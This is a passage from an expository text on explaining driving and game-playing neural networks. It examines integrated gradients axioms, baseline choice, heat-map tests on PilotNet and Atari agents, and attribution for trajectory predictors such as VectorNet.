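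Finally, symmetry means that two inputs must get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. In the toy planner, let c and l be the presence of the car and the light, each from 0 to 1, and let the braking be min(1, c + l). When both are present, IG gives each a half. But the rule could also be written as max(c, l), which gives the same braking in all four real cases: neither, the car, the light, or both. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that IG doesn't exist for that version. The straight line from the baseline to the input runs along c = l, where the function has no gradient. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two formulas differ for half-present cars and half-lit lights. But it makes IG depend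 on how a network treats inputs that never occur on a road.

### The dispute over uniqueness

The 2017 paper also made the stronger claim that the axioms leave essentially no alternative to IG, but mathematicians have since found errors in both steps of the argument. The first step was that any method with implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and a zero for unused inputs has to be a path method, meaning that it adds up gradients along some route from the baseline to the input. The second was that, among single routes, only the straight line preserves symmetry.

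Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, disputed the claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only to inputs that have equal values at both the start and the end of the path. When they don't, the path can take any shape, and Lerma and Lucas constructed a curved one that still satisfies the definition.

In the braking rule, speed and gap aren't interchangeable, so symmetry doesn't restrict the route from (0, 100) to (10, 10). If the route closes the gap first and then raises the speed, the speed gets all 6, because the planner never brakes while the closing speed is zero. If it raises the speed first, the gap gets all 6. Both routes satisfy completeness. The straight line's 2.14 and 3.86 lie between these extremes, as do the Shapley values of 3 and 3, which average the two orders.

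Lerma and Lucas also repaired the proof of completeness, whose assumptions about the network's smoothness were too weak. They still supported using straight lines. They admit that their counterexample is artificial, and the straight line is the simplest route that works.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, challenged the claim that only path methods satisfy the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues had taken the claim from the economics of cost sharing, where a theorem describes the fair ways to divide a bill among customers. The theorem assumes that the total cost never falls when somebody demands more, and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks don't have to meet these conditions; braking, for example, falls as the gap grows. Without these conditions, the axioms also allow paths that double back on themselves,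 which the theorem was supposed to exclude.

They fix this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that if moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output, no input may get a negative attribution. Between (0, 100) and (10, 10), raising the closing speed or shrinking the gap never reduces the braking, so both attributions must be zero or more. With this axiom added, every method that satisfies the axioms, including IG and the Shapley value, is an average over routes that never double back.

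The 2023 paper then gave four sound ways to single out IG. The easiest to follow adds an axiom about units to the one about symmetry. Attributions shouldn't change if an engineer converts the gap from metres to feet or measures it from a different zero point. Such changes can turn any baseline into (0, 0) and any input that differs from it in every coordinate into (1, 1). The coordinates then start equal and end equal, so symmetry forces them to move in step, which gives IG's straight-line path.

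Another of the four starts from products. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each input half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's division more equitable, but opinions could differ in other cases. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, IG gives all the credit to x₁ because it limits the output, while the Shapley value splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves called a preference between those two answers subjective.

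So the uniqueness claim still holds, with better axioms than the original ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn still think it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method", and they suggest using the special axioms as a guide to where IG is suitable. A more pressing limit for an auditor is that all these theorems take the baseline as given and offer no help in choosing it.

### Four baselines for one emergency stop

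The next table repeats the calculation for the same emergency stop (v = 10, g = 10) with four baselines. For comparison, it also includes Shapley values, calculated with missing inputs set to the baseline.

| Baseline (speed, gap) | Situation it represents | IG: speed | IG: gap | Shapley: speed | Shapley: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 100) | Nearly empty road | +2.14 | +3.86 | +3 | +3 |
| (0, 0) | Bumper to bumper at equal speeds | +7.5 | −1.5 | +6 | 0 |
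| (0, 10) | Following at this distance at equal speeds | +6 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| (10, 100) | Closing just as fast on a distant car | 0 | +6 | 0 | +6 |

Each pair of attributions adds up to 6, as completeness requires. But the gap is the main reason to brake in the first pair, a reason against braking in the second, irrelevant in the third, and the only reason to brake in the fourth.

The arithmetic is the same as before. From the baseline (0, 0), the demand is 8α, which is below the limit for the first three quarters of the line. Speed gets 10 × 0.75 = 7.5, which is more than the brakes can deliver. The gap gets 10 × (−0.2) × 0.75 = −1.5, which is negative because the gap grows from 0 to 10 m and more room means less braking. Only the speed changes from (0, 10), and only the gap changes from (10, 100), so the input that changes gets the full 6.

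Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, and the blog post says this lets us read the attributions "as a property of the input alone". But the braking rule gives exactly zero for all four baselines, so the advice doesn't rule any of them out, and the attributions clearly still depend on which one we choose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that many implementations use an all-zeros baseline by default. Here, that baseline represents a vehicle touching the car in front. An inattentive engineer is therefore most likely to get the oddest result, in which the 10 m gap counts as a reason not to brake even though impact is one second away.

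Even when engineers agree on a baseline situation, they may still have to choose its input values. A truly empty road has no car ahead, and therefore no gap or closing speed, so an engineer has to make up numbers for both. If the gap is set to 200 m instead of 100 m, the attributions become +1.25 for speed and +4.75 for the gap. The planner doesn't brake in either case, and most people would call both roads empty.

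### The same problem in real networks

The same problems arise beyond this toy rule. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which changing the baseline from zero to the average input reversed the sign of most attributions for the same model and the same input. With images, black pixels don't differ from a black baseline, so IG gives them zero attribution even if the network relies on them. Lundstrom and colleagues use a blackbird as their example, and IG would have the same problem with a planner that brakes for a black car.

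The baseline also affects how well IG scores in tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored attribution methods on 500 photographs by inserting and deleting the pixels that each method ranked highest. On the same network, IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph (higher is better), so changing the baseline nearly doubled the score.

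A deletion test needs its own baseline to replace the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves for a simple linear model that IG is among the best methods if the replacement is zero, while plain gradients are among the best if it is random noise. An auditor therefore can't settle the choice by picking whatever scores highest on a benchmark.

Researchers keep proposing ways to address the baseline problem. Expected Gradients averages IG over many baselines drawn from real data. Other variants start from a blurred image, change the integration path, or search for a baseline by optimisation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists about half a dozen of these variants before adding its own method. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls IG a "gold standard" but names the baseline as its most notable practical weakness. Nine years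 after the original IG paper, the question of which baseline to use does not look close to being settled.

Averaging over baselines is the most popular remedy, but it can make things worse. If the four baselines in the table are equally likely, the average attribution is +3.91 for speed and +2.09 for the gap, which conceals that the gap's attribution ranged from −1.5 to +6. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found a real case of this in a model that predicts bicycle rentals. For one prediction, the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution because positive and negative values cancelled out, yet it had the largest attribution of all the inputs in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons.

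### What changing the inputs would reveal

By comparison, a counterfactual test varies one input while holding the other fixed. With the closing speed fixed at 10 m/s, the braking stays at 6 until the gap exceeds 20 m, then falls by 0.2 per metre and reaches zero at 50 m. With the gap fixed at 10 m, the braking stays at 6 as the closing speed drops to 8 m/s, then falls to zero at 2 m/s.

An engineer can tell directly from these statements that the planner had room to spare, that a 5 m error in measuring the gap wouldn't have mattered, and that a car more than 50 m away would have had no effect. The engineer couldn't work out any of this from the attributions +2.14 and +3.86.

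An attribution also does not measure how much the output would change if someone changed the input. The gap has an attribution of +3.86, but moving the car to 100 m while the closing speed stays the same reduces the braking by the full 6. Removing the closing speed while the gap stays the same also reduces it by 6, because the planner brakes this hard only when the speed is high and the gap is small. These two effects add up to 12, whereas completeness requires the attributions to sum to 6. Sarpong and Commey list reading attributions as predictions of such changes among the common errors in published work.

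Counterfactual tests also need replacement values, because changing the gap to 15 m gives a different result from changing it to 100 m. A tester can try every value and draw the whole curve when there are only two inputs. This is impractical with thousands of inputs that interact, so a single number for each input becomes attractive again.

The methods agree in two rows of the table. When the baseline differs from the actual situation in only one input, IG must attribute the entire change in output to that input to satisfy completeness, and the counterfactual test measures the same change. The choice of route also doesn't matter in this case, as long as the route doesn't double back. But the gradients are then unnecessary, because running the planner twice gives the same answer.

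### The contrastive defence

Defenders of IG reply that different baselines give different answers because they correspond to different questions. This position is respectable and has roots outside computer science. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) quotes Miller's review of how people explain things to each other, which found that an explanation always has the form "Why P rather than Q?". Q is often unstated, but a listener who assumes the wrong Q will misunderstand the answer.

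In these terms, the first row of the table explains why the planner braked instead of behaving as it would on an empty road. The third explains why it braked instead of behaving as it would when following at this distance at a steady speed. The gap made no difference in that comparison because it was the same in both cases. The negative figure for the bumper-to-bumper baseline also makes sense, because this vehicle has more room than one touching the vehicle in front and so needs to brake less, but nobody needed that comparison.

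Merrick and Taly build a method on this idea. Taly, who co-invented IG, had earlier looked for a neutral baseline rather than choosing one deliberately. They now propose that the person who needs the explanation first state the contrast, then choose reference inputs to match. If a program grades an essay B+, for instance, the useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, not with all essays. When they explained why a model had rejected a loan application, the applicant's income and credit score seemed to contribute nothing when they compared the application with all others, but did contribute when they compared it with accepted ones.

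Sarpong and Commey sensibly count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) even regards an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes the question explicit, but warns that a physically impossible baseline may cause problems. A network has learned nothing about situations that never occur, so its gradients there may be meaningless.

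The defence is right about the total but claims too much about how it is divided. The question "Why brake at 6 rather than 0, as on an empty road?" sets the total to be explained at 6 m/s², but it doesn't determine how much of that belongs to speed and how much to the gap, since both differ from the empty road and braking required both. IG gives them 2.14 and 3.86, the Shapley value gives them 3 each, and a bent path can give either one anything from none of the total to all of it. Each is a convention for splitting a joint effect, so a reader who knows the question but not the convention can still misread the figures.

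### What an auditor has to fix in advance

Someone who can choose the baseline after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the conclusion they want. A developer defending the planner could choose (10, 100) and report that the gap accounted for all of the braking. A critic could choose (0, 10) and report that the gap accounted for none of it. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly. The auditor therefore needs to write down several things, including the baseline, before anyone computes an attribution.

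The contrast comes first, in words, and then the baseline that represents it, including the made-up values for things that are absent. The baseline should be a situation that the planner could meet on the road. *FRInGe* (2026) mentions a helpful precedent from particle physics, where analysts averaged over ordinary background events in place of an all-zeros input and got more meaningful attributions. The equivalent for a planner might be a set of recorded scenes in which nothing called for braking. If the auditor uses a set, the report should give the spread of the attributions as well as their average. (For a model that outputs whole trajectories, choosing such a baseline takes considerably more work.)

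The auditor has to name a single number as the output and define the inputs, because dividing the inputs differently changes the attributions. Suppose the closing speed of 10 m/s is the vehicle's own 15 m/s minus the 5 m/s of the car ahead, and the planner receives those two speeds separately. With both speeds at zero and a gap of 100 m as the baseline, the single attribution of +2.14 for closing speed becomes +3.21 for the vehicle's own speed and −1.07 for the other car's. All of these choices are on Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions.

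The remaining settings are technical: the route, the number of steps, and how far the total may differ from the actual change in output before the auditor rejects the calculation. With a 5 per cent tolerance, the 20-step result for the braking rule would fail.

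## Heat maps on a steering network and on game-playing agents

The braking rule had only two inputs, so an engineer could check its attributions against complete curves of the planner's behaviour. A camera image has thousands of pixels, too many to check this way. The engineers who first tried to explain camera-driven networks drew heat maps and judged them by eye. If the lane markings lit up, they concluded that the network was steering by the markings. Between 2017 and 2019, three groups tested conclusions like this by changing the image or the game behind it, and each test supported them less than the one before.

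### PilotNet and the shifted road

PilotNet, NVIDIA's camera-based steering network, expresses its output as 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn the car should make. Five convolutional layers slide small filters across the image and record, in grids called feature maps, how strongly each filter responds at each place. Three fully connected layers then combine these responses into the one output. NVIDIA trained the network to copy human drivers. (*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version that outputs a trajectory.)

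*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a method meant to find which parts of the image determined the steering. The method first averages the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one grid per layer. It then enlarges the deepest grid, which is the coarsest, to the size of the grid before it and multiplies the two cell by cell. It repeats these steps with the result, layer by layer, back to the image.

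If the deepest grid has two cells, (0, 3), and the grid before it has four, (2, 1, 0, 4), stretching the first gives (0, 0, 3, 3), and multiplying the two cell by cell gives (0, 0, 0, 12). Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the map is (0, 0, 0, 1). The response of 2 on the left is lost because the deeper layer was zero there. Most of the same team had explained the reasoning a year earlier in *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016). They assumed that deeper layers contain less and less that is irrelevant to the output, so whatever is still active at the end must matter.

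The steering network's heat maps looked sensible. They highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars but not a crosswalk line. On a road without markings, they highlighted the cars parked along its edge. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the team knew, was not in the training data.

Bojarski and colleagues also tested the heat maps by shifting parts of each image. They split the image into two parts, one containing every pixel whose map value exceeded a threshold, plus a margin of 30 pixels, and the other containing the rest. They shifted only the first part sideways, then only the second, then the whole image, and recorded the change in 1/r each time. Across 200 images, the median change from shifting the highlighted part grew in proportion to the shift and was nearly as large as the change from shifting the whole image. Shifting the background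 had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that, in a typical road scene, the highlighted regions together contain most of what PilotNet uses to steer. The test could also have shown that the map had missed something, if the background had had a large effect.

It leaves a good deal open, though. All the highlighted objects moved together, so the test can't separate a lane line from the bush beside it, even though the paper singles out bushes as something PilotNet learned to recognise. The margin is generous: a highlighted line 5 pixels wide becomes a strip about 65 pixels wide, and the paper doesn't report how much of the image such strips cover. A median is little help to an auditor who worries about the one scene in 200 where the car steers by a shadow. And no rival map took the same test. A simple edge detector would also have highlighted lane lines, kerbs and car outlines, and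 it might have done just as well. (Tests that randomise a network's weights later raised this doubt about other heat maps.)

A deeper problem with the method is that the calculation stops at the last convolutional layer and never uses the three layers that turn features into steering. If an engineer replaced those layers with ones that steer left whenever the original steers right, the map would stay the same. The theorem in the *VisualBackProp* paper doesn't help here, because it too concerns only the last convolutional layer. It defines a pixel's contribution by multiplying the connection weights along each path from the pixel to that layer (with a correction for biases) and adding up the products. VisualBackProp uses activations instead of weights, so a pixel that lowers a feature's value can get the same positive score as one that raises it.

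In *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021) used the method on a self-driving electric wheelchair. Because the method left out the fully connected layers, they extended it back through them, following only the strongest 10 per cent of the connections. The new maps highlighted a stop sign, which Kobayashi and Enomoto counted as a success because a driver would also watch the sign. This checks whether the maps are plausible, whereas the shift test, despite its gaps, checked faithfulness.

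Chalom (2024), in *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, rebuilt the PilotNet experiment with six network architectures. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolutional feature maps by the gradient of the output and so does depend on the later layers. Chalom combined the maps with labels for what each part of the image showed, to get a profile of each network during training. By this measure, three of the six networks had learned meaningful context. Two deliberately simple networks, used as controls, drove well on the training data and badly on other data, and their profiles were almost empty. The profiles agreed with the driving scores for these controls, but the scores on other data were already enough to identify the problem.

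### Kim and Canny mask the bright patches

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the heat map into the network. The convolutional layers reduce each image to a 10-by-20 grid, and the network multiplies the features in each cell by an attention weight before it computes the steering. The 200 weights form the heat map when drawn over the image. Adding attention made little difference to the steering error in tests on about 16 hours of recorded driving.

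Kim and Canny expected many of the bright patches to be false alarms. They argue that an attention mechanism has to pass on anything that might matter, so it also highlights trees and bushes where road signs often stand, which the later layers may then ignore. To test which patches affected the output, their program sampled 500 points from the map, grouped neighbouring points into patches, blacked out one patch at a time and ran the network again. It kept the patches that changed the output and deleted the others.

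It deleted 62 per cent of the patches on a Comma.ai dataset and 58 per cent on one from a Hyundai research centre. Anyone who read the original map as a list of reasons would have been wrong about more than half of them.

These figures may overstate the problem. Masking one patch at a time misses redundant cues, such as the left and right lane lines, just as it missed both the car and the red light in the toy planner. The figures also count bright and dim patches equally, so the deleted patches may have held much less than half of the attention.

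The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as an effect. Its introduction describes a change in the network's output, but its method section measures a loss of accuracy in predicting the human driver's steering. Suppose a patch of glare pulls the steering to the left. Masking the glare would make the steering more accurate, so a filter based on lost accuracy would delete a patch that an auditor needs to see. With either measure, the filter can only remove false alarms, not restore a cue that the map missed.

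Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, used masking to compare the heat maps themselves. They tested three networks that predict whether a car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. They covered more and more of each image, starting with the parts that a map ranked highest, and measured how far the networks' outputs still agreed with the original ones. Less agreement means a more faithful map. On one network, integrated gradients scored 42.2, better than plain gradients (46.4) and Grad-CAM (47.3). But when five licensed drivers rated the maps from 1 to 5, integrated gradients got the lowest average of the three, 2.74 against 2.99 and 2.91. The drivers' ranking therefore differed from the masking test's, though the gaps were small and so was the panel. A fourth method, which masks whole objects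 and scores them by the effect, did best on both measures for all three networks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a method that works by masking is naturally suited to a masking test.

### Stories about Atari agents

Researchers who trained networks to play video games also relied on heat maps, and interpreted them more elaborately. Their reinforcement-learning agents choose actions from the pixels on the screen, much as an end-to-end planner chooses them from camera images. The agents are easier to test than a planner on a real road, because a researcher can modify the game.

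Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, produced some of the best-known examples. They blurred the screen around one point, ran the agent again and computed

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖².

Here u(I) is the list of the agent's scores for its possible actions on the original screen I, and u(I′) is the corresponding list for the blurred screen I′. Repeating this at points across the screen gives a map.

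Each value in such a map is the result of a small experiment, so there is little to dispute. Greydanus and colleagues' interpretations went much further. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map highlighted the part of the wall where a tunnel was forming, and they wrote that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". In Space Invaders, the map highlighted an alien before the agent shot it, which they described as a sophisticated aiming strategy. In Pong, the map highlighted little but the agent's own paddle before a winning shot, and they took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that beat this particular opponent.

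Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on heat maps in 11 of them. All 46 equated the bright areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence.

In those three cases, the agents' behaviour agreed with what the researchers had inferred from the heat maps. One team suspected from its maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its movements, so it placed an extra pellet right beside the usual route, and the agent went past without eating it. The same team turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Another team concluded that an agent steering a submarine had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, then watched several games and found that it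 mostly died of suffocation.

Many of the other claims would be hard to test. One is that the agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another, about a racing game, is that "the agent celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target. Atrey and colleagues call the diver claim unfalsifiable, because it is unclear what observation could prove it wrong. Even if the agent didn't shoot the diver, it could still have mistaken it for an enemy and been busy elsewhere.

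Their remedy is to put each story in a fixed form, which states that certain things on the screen are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. In the Breakout case, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and therefore moves its paddle to send the ball there. This makes the story testable, because if the agent has learned to identify tunnels, the bright area should move with the tunnel when somebody shifts it along the wall.

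The kind of change also matters. Blurring or blacking out pixels produces a screen that the game could never show, which Atrey and colleagues call a distortion. They preferred to change the state of the game, such as the position of the bricks, and let the game draw the new screen, using a version of the Atari games built for such experiments. A third kind of change alters more than the tester intended, as when teleporting the player also changes its distance to everything else. Edits to a driving scene can be of the same three kinds. PilotNet's sliding road and Kim and Canny's black patches were both distortions.

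### What happened when the games changed

Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations, one in Breakout and two in Amidar, a maze game in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies.

Shifting the bricks in Breakout to the left made the tunnel less bright in the heat map, and shifting them to the right made it brighter. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was, which doesn't fit the idea that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

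In the heat maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, possibly because the agent uses the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent played worse to varying degrees, typically because it died early. Yet the score stayed about as bright as in a normal game, and changes in its brightness were at best weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27 for one type of map).

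The third explanation was that enemies become brighter on the map as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid nearby enemies. Maps made by the blurring method gave this some support, since all five enemies became slightly brighter as their distance fell, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when Atrey and colleagues deliberately moved the enemies, the correlations scattered around zero, from −0.13 to +0.13. Something else during play had presumably linked distance and brightness.

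None of the three stories proved entirely correct. The one about the score came closest, and it is the most useful for a driving audit. The map correctly highlighted the score display, which affects the agent's play although it is unrelated to where the enemies are, like the dashboard light in the braking example. But the brightness of the highlight did not indicate how much a particular change to the score would harm the agent's play.

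However, the case against the tunnel story is weaker than it looks, because Atrey and colleagues checked whether the bright area followed the tunnel but not whether the ball did. An agent might aim well at a tunnel on the left while the map stays dark there, in which case the map would be at fault. Likewise, they measured how bright the enemies were on the map, not how well the agent avoided them. They measured the agent's behavior only in the experiment with the score.

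### Exploratory and explanatory use

Atrey and colleagues conclude that a heat map is an exploratory tool and not an explanatory one. It can suggest a hypothesis about what the agent's behaviour depends on. To test the hypothesis, somebody has to change that thing and see whether the behaviour changes. (Current audits that remove cars and pedestrians from a planner's scene rest on the same principle.)

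In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) report a case in which heat maps matched how agents behaved when tested. They trained Breakout agents with four learning algorithms, ten agents for each, and added up the map values over each kind of object. The bricks received about 60 per cent of the total for two of the algorithms and about 20 per cent for the other two. Scores in normal play did not reveal this difference, and one algorithm from the first pair scored about as well as the second pair. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the agents with the high brick share failed almost completely at points during training, while the others played as before. Changing the colour of the wall or the score display, which had little share in any of the maps, had no measurable effect on any agent's play.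 Three other ways of computing the maps also gave the first pair the higher brick share.

The best reply to the critics is that an engineer could have found the weakness by recolouring the bricks without any map, but would first have had to think of doing so. The amount of computation also favours using fast maps to choose what to test. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues needs about 256 extra runs of the network for one 80-by-80 image, because it tests every fifth pixel in each direction. An hour of video at 20 frames a second has 72,000 frames, so mapping all of it would take more than 18 million runs. VisualBackProp needs no extra runs and less computation than a single run, and NVIDIA could display its maps live in the test car. Its inventors presented it as a debugging tool. An engineer can skim an hour of its maps, pick ten odd-looking frames and run the slower experiments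 on those.

Greydanus and colleagues also have evidence that maps can reveal a planted fault. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a few hint pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random pixels instead. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps for the first kind highlighted the hint pixels. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind, 35 per cent said the control agent had the more robust strategy before they saw the maps, and 58 per cent said so afterwards. The maps were right in this case, but a wrong map might well have swayed the students just as easily.

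An agent playing Ms. Pac-Man kept running into ghosts, and its heat maps did not highlight them. This prompted the researchers to look at how the game rewarded the agent. They found that there was no penalty for being caught, which anyone could check without the maps.

The ghosts' darkness on the heat map was noticeable because ghosts are known to matter in Ms. Pac-Man. An engineer would have no such reason to investigate an unexpected cue that is dark on the map, and would miss it by experimenting only on bright areas. Some experiments therefore need to test areas that are dark on the map, preferably chosen at random.

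## Attribution on models that output trajectories

PilotNet outputs one steering value and an Atari agent picks one of a few moves, but many current planners output a whole path. TuringPAI-Drive, which the Chinese carmaker XPeng describes in *TuringPAI* (2026), plans six seconds ahead as 72 waypoints, or 144 numbers if each waypoint has two coordinates. Integrated gradients (IG) and the Shapley value can each explain only one number at a time, so whoever uses them must first reduce the path to a single number, called the scalar target.

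### Four targets for one path

Suppose a planner outputs waypoints at two, four and six seconds, and would drive straight ahead on an empty road. A parked van shifts the first waypoint 1 metre to the left, and a row of cones further on shifts the second 1 metre to the right. By six seconds the path is back in the middle of the lane. With the empty road as the baseline, IG and the Shapley value agree because the van and the cones affect different waypoints.

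| Scalar target | Van | Cones |
|---|---|---|
| Offset to the left at 2 seconds | +1 | 0 |
| Offset to the left at 6 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the three offsets to the left | +1 | −1 |
| Sum of squared distances from the empty-road path | +1 | +1 |

The plan is the same in every row. An engineer who made the natural choice of attributing the final position would find that neither obstacle mattered. An investigator who wants to know why the vehicle swerved left needs the top row.

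Computing a separate attribution for every coordinate avoids the choice, but at 200 steps each, 144 coordinates require 28,800 gradient calculations per scene and produce too many heat maps to study easily. Adding up the coordinates first requires only 200 calculations. However, IG is linear, so the map for the sum is the sum of the 144 maps, and a pixel that pushes one waypoint left and another right can vanish from it because its contributions cancel out.

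Another option is to measure how far the path is from a reference path. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) uses the planner's original plan as the reference and scores image regions by how far the plan moves when they are kept or removed. Plain gradients would be useless with this target because the distance is at its minimum, zero, at the actual input, so a tiny change in any pixel has no first-order effect. The reference can also be the path somebody actually drove, in which case the attribution explains the model's accuracy.

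Two of the best-known studies of trajectory models chose accuracy as the quantity to attribute. They examined predictors, which forecast where other road users will go, rather than planners. Both kinds of model output trajectories, and errors in a forecast carry over to a planner that relies on it.

### A predictor in unfamiliar places

Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, used IG to investigate why a predictor called VectorNet fails in places it was not trained on. (*SCOUT* (2021) had already applied IG to another predictor, treating the strengths of the links between road users as the inputs.)

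VectorNet represents a scene as lines, such as lane markings, road borders and the recent path of each road user. Each line consists of short arrows, which have start and end coordinates, a code for their type, a motion state (such as speed and heading) and a number identifying the line they belong to. From one second of observation, the network predicts one vehicle's path for the next three seconds.

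Lu and colleagues trained a copy of VectorNet at each of six locations in the INTERACTION dataset and tested every copy at all six. They counted a forecast as a miss if its final position was off by more than 1 metre sideways, or by more than a lengthwise limit of 1 to 2 metres that depended on the vehicle's speed. The table gives the miss rates, in per cent, of the copies with the worst and best averages.

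| Tested at | Trained on the Chinese expressway | Trained at the US roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese expressway, main lanes | 9.6 | 28.2 |
| Chinese expressway, on-ramp | 72.1 | 55.2 |
| US roundabout | 72.0 | 20.7 |
| German roundabout | 89.0 | 42.8 |
| US intersection GL | 89.4 | 52.8 |
| US intersection MA | 70.3 | 38.7 |

The copy trained on the expressway did well there but missed most of the time everywhere else, even on the same expressway's ramp. More training data can matter more than local data. At the German roundabout, the copy trained there on only about 11,000 examples missed 45.5 per cent of the time, more often than the copy trained at the American roundabout.

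To explain the failures, Lu and colleagues used the negative mean squared error as their scalar target:

F = −(1/T) × Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖².

Here ŷₜ is the predicted position at time t, yₜ is the true position, and T is the number of time steps. A positive attribution means that the input brought the forecast closer to the true trajectory.

The baseline represents absence in two ways. The type code and line number are set to zero, which works well because zero then means "no such type" and "no such line". Zero is a poor choice for speed because it means the vehicle has stopped, which is highly informative to the network. For coordinates, speeds and headings, the baseline therefore uses the actual values plus random Gaussian noise. The baseline was meant to give the worst possible accuracy, and in a check VectorNet did much worse on it than on either the real input or an all-zeros baseline.

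The argument about speed is sound, but "worst possible accuracy" is not well defined for this target because squared error has no upper limit, unlike a classifier's probability, which can't fall below zero. Noise that causes a forecast error of 10 metres leaves about 100 m² to divide among the inputs, and noise that causes an error of 20 metres leaves about 400 m². The amount of noise therefore determines the size of the attributions and may change how they are divided. The baseline also describes a scene the network would never encounter on a road, with scattered road borders and vehicles that jump about.

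At intersection GL, Lu and colleagues compared the two copies in the table. For the expressway copy, 68 per cent of the attribution went to the target vehicle's own past path, 28 per cent to other road users' paths and 4 per cent to the map. For the roundabout copy, the shares were 58, 26 and 16 per cent. They concluded that the expressway copy had learned to follow traffic and ignore the map, because a network trained on driving in the main lanes of an expressway needs to learn little from road layout.

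This diagnosis is plausible and fits the miss rates, but two copies are weak evidence for it, especially as the roundabout copy had more than twice as many training examples. Deleting the map would have been an easy, direct test, because the expressway copy's forecasts should hardly change if it doesn't use the map.

The individual heat maps are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues identify three patterns behind bad forecasts. In "ineffectiveness" cases, the network gave high attributions to stop lines and other markings that its training had not covered, but could not use them. In "blindfold" cases, it concentrated on one or a few lines. One such network relied on a vehicle's past path and missed a left turn in a roundabout. In "disregard" cases, it gave low attributions to something important, such as the road border in a turn. High, concentrated and low attributions therefore all count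 as explanations of failure, yet one of the successful examples also has a high attribution on a single road border. These categories are so flexible that an analyst who knows a forecast was wrong can nearly always find a reason in the map.

The maps also show absolute values, so a dark stop line could have made the network's output either more or less accurate. The sign would distinguish the two, since accuracy is the attribution target. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show whether a network gives weight to the right features, but not how it gets from correlations to causal relationships.

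### Removing a neighbour properly

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) tested whether models that predict the path of a person or vehicle use information about the people and vehicles nearby. The developers had credited part of these models' success to modelling interactions with them.

The study uses Shapley values. For n inputs, forming the set N, the value of input i is

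φᵢ = Σ [1 / (n × C(n−1, |S|))] × [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in S, C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size, and ν(S) is the result when the model has only the inputs in S. The formula gives the same answer as averaging over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

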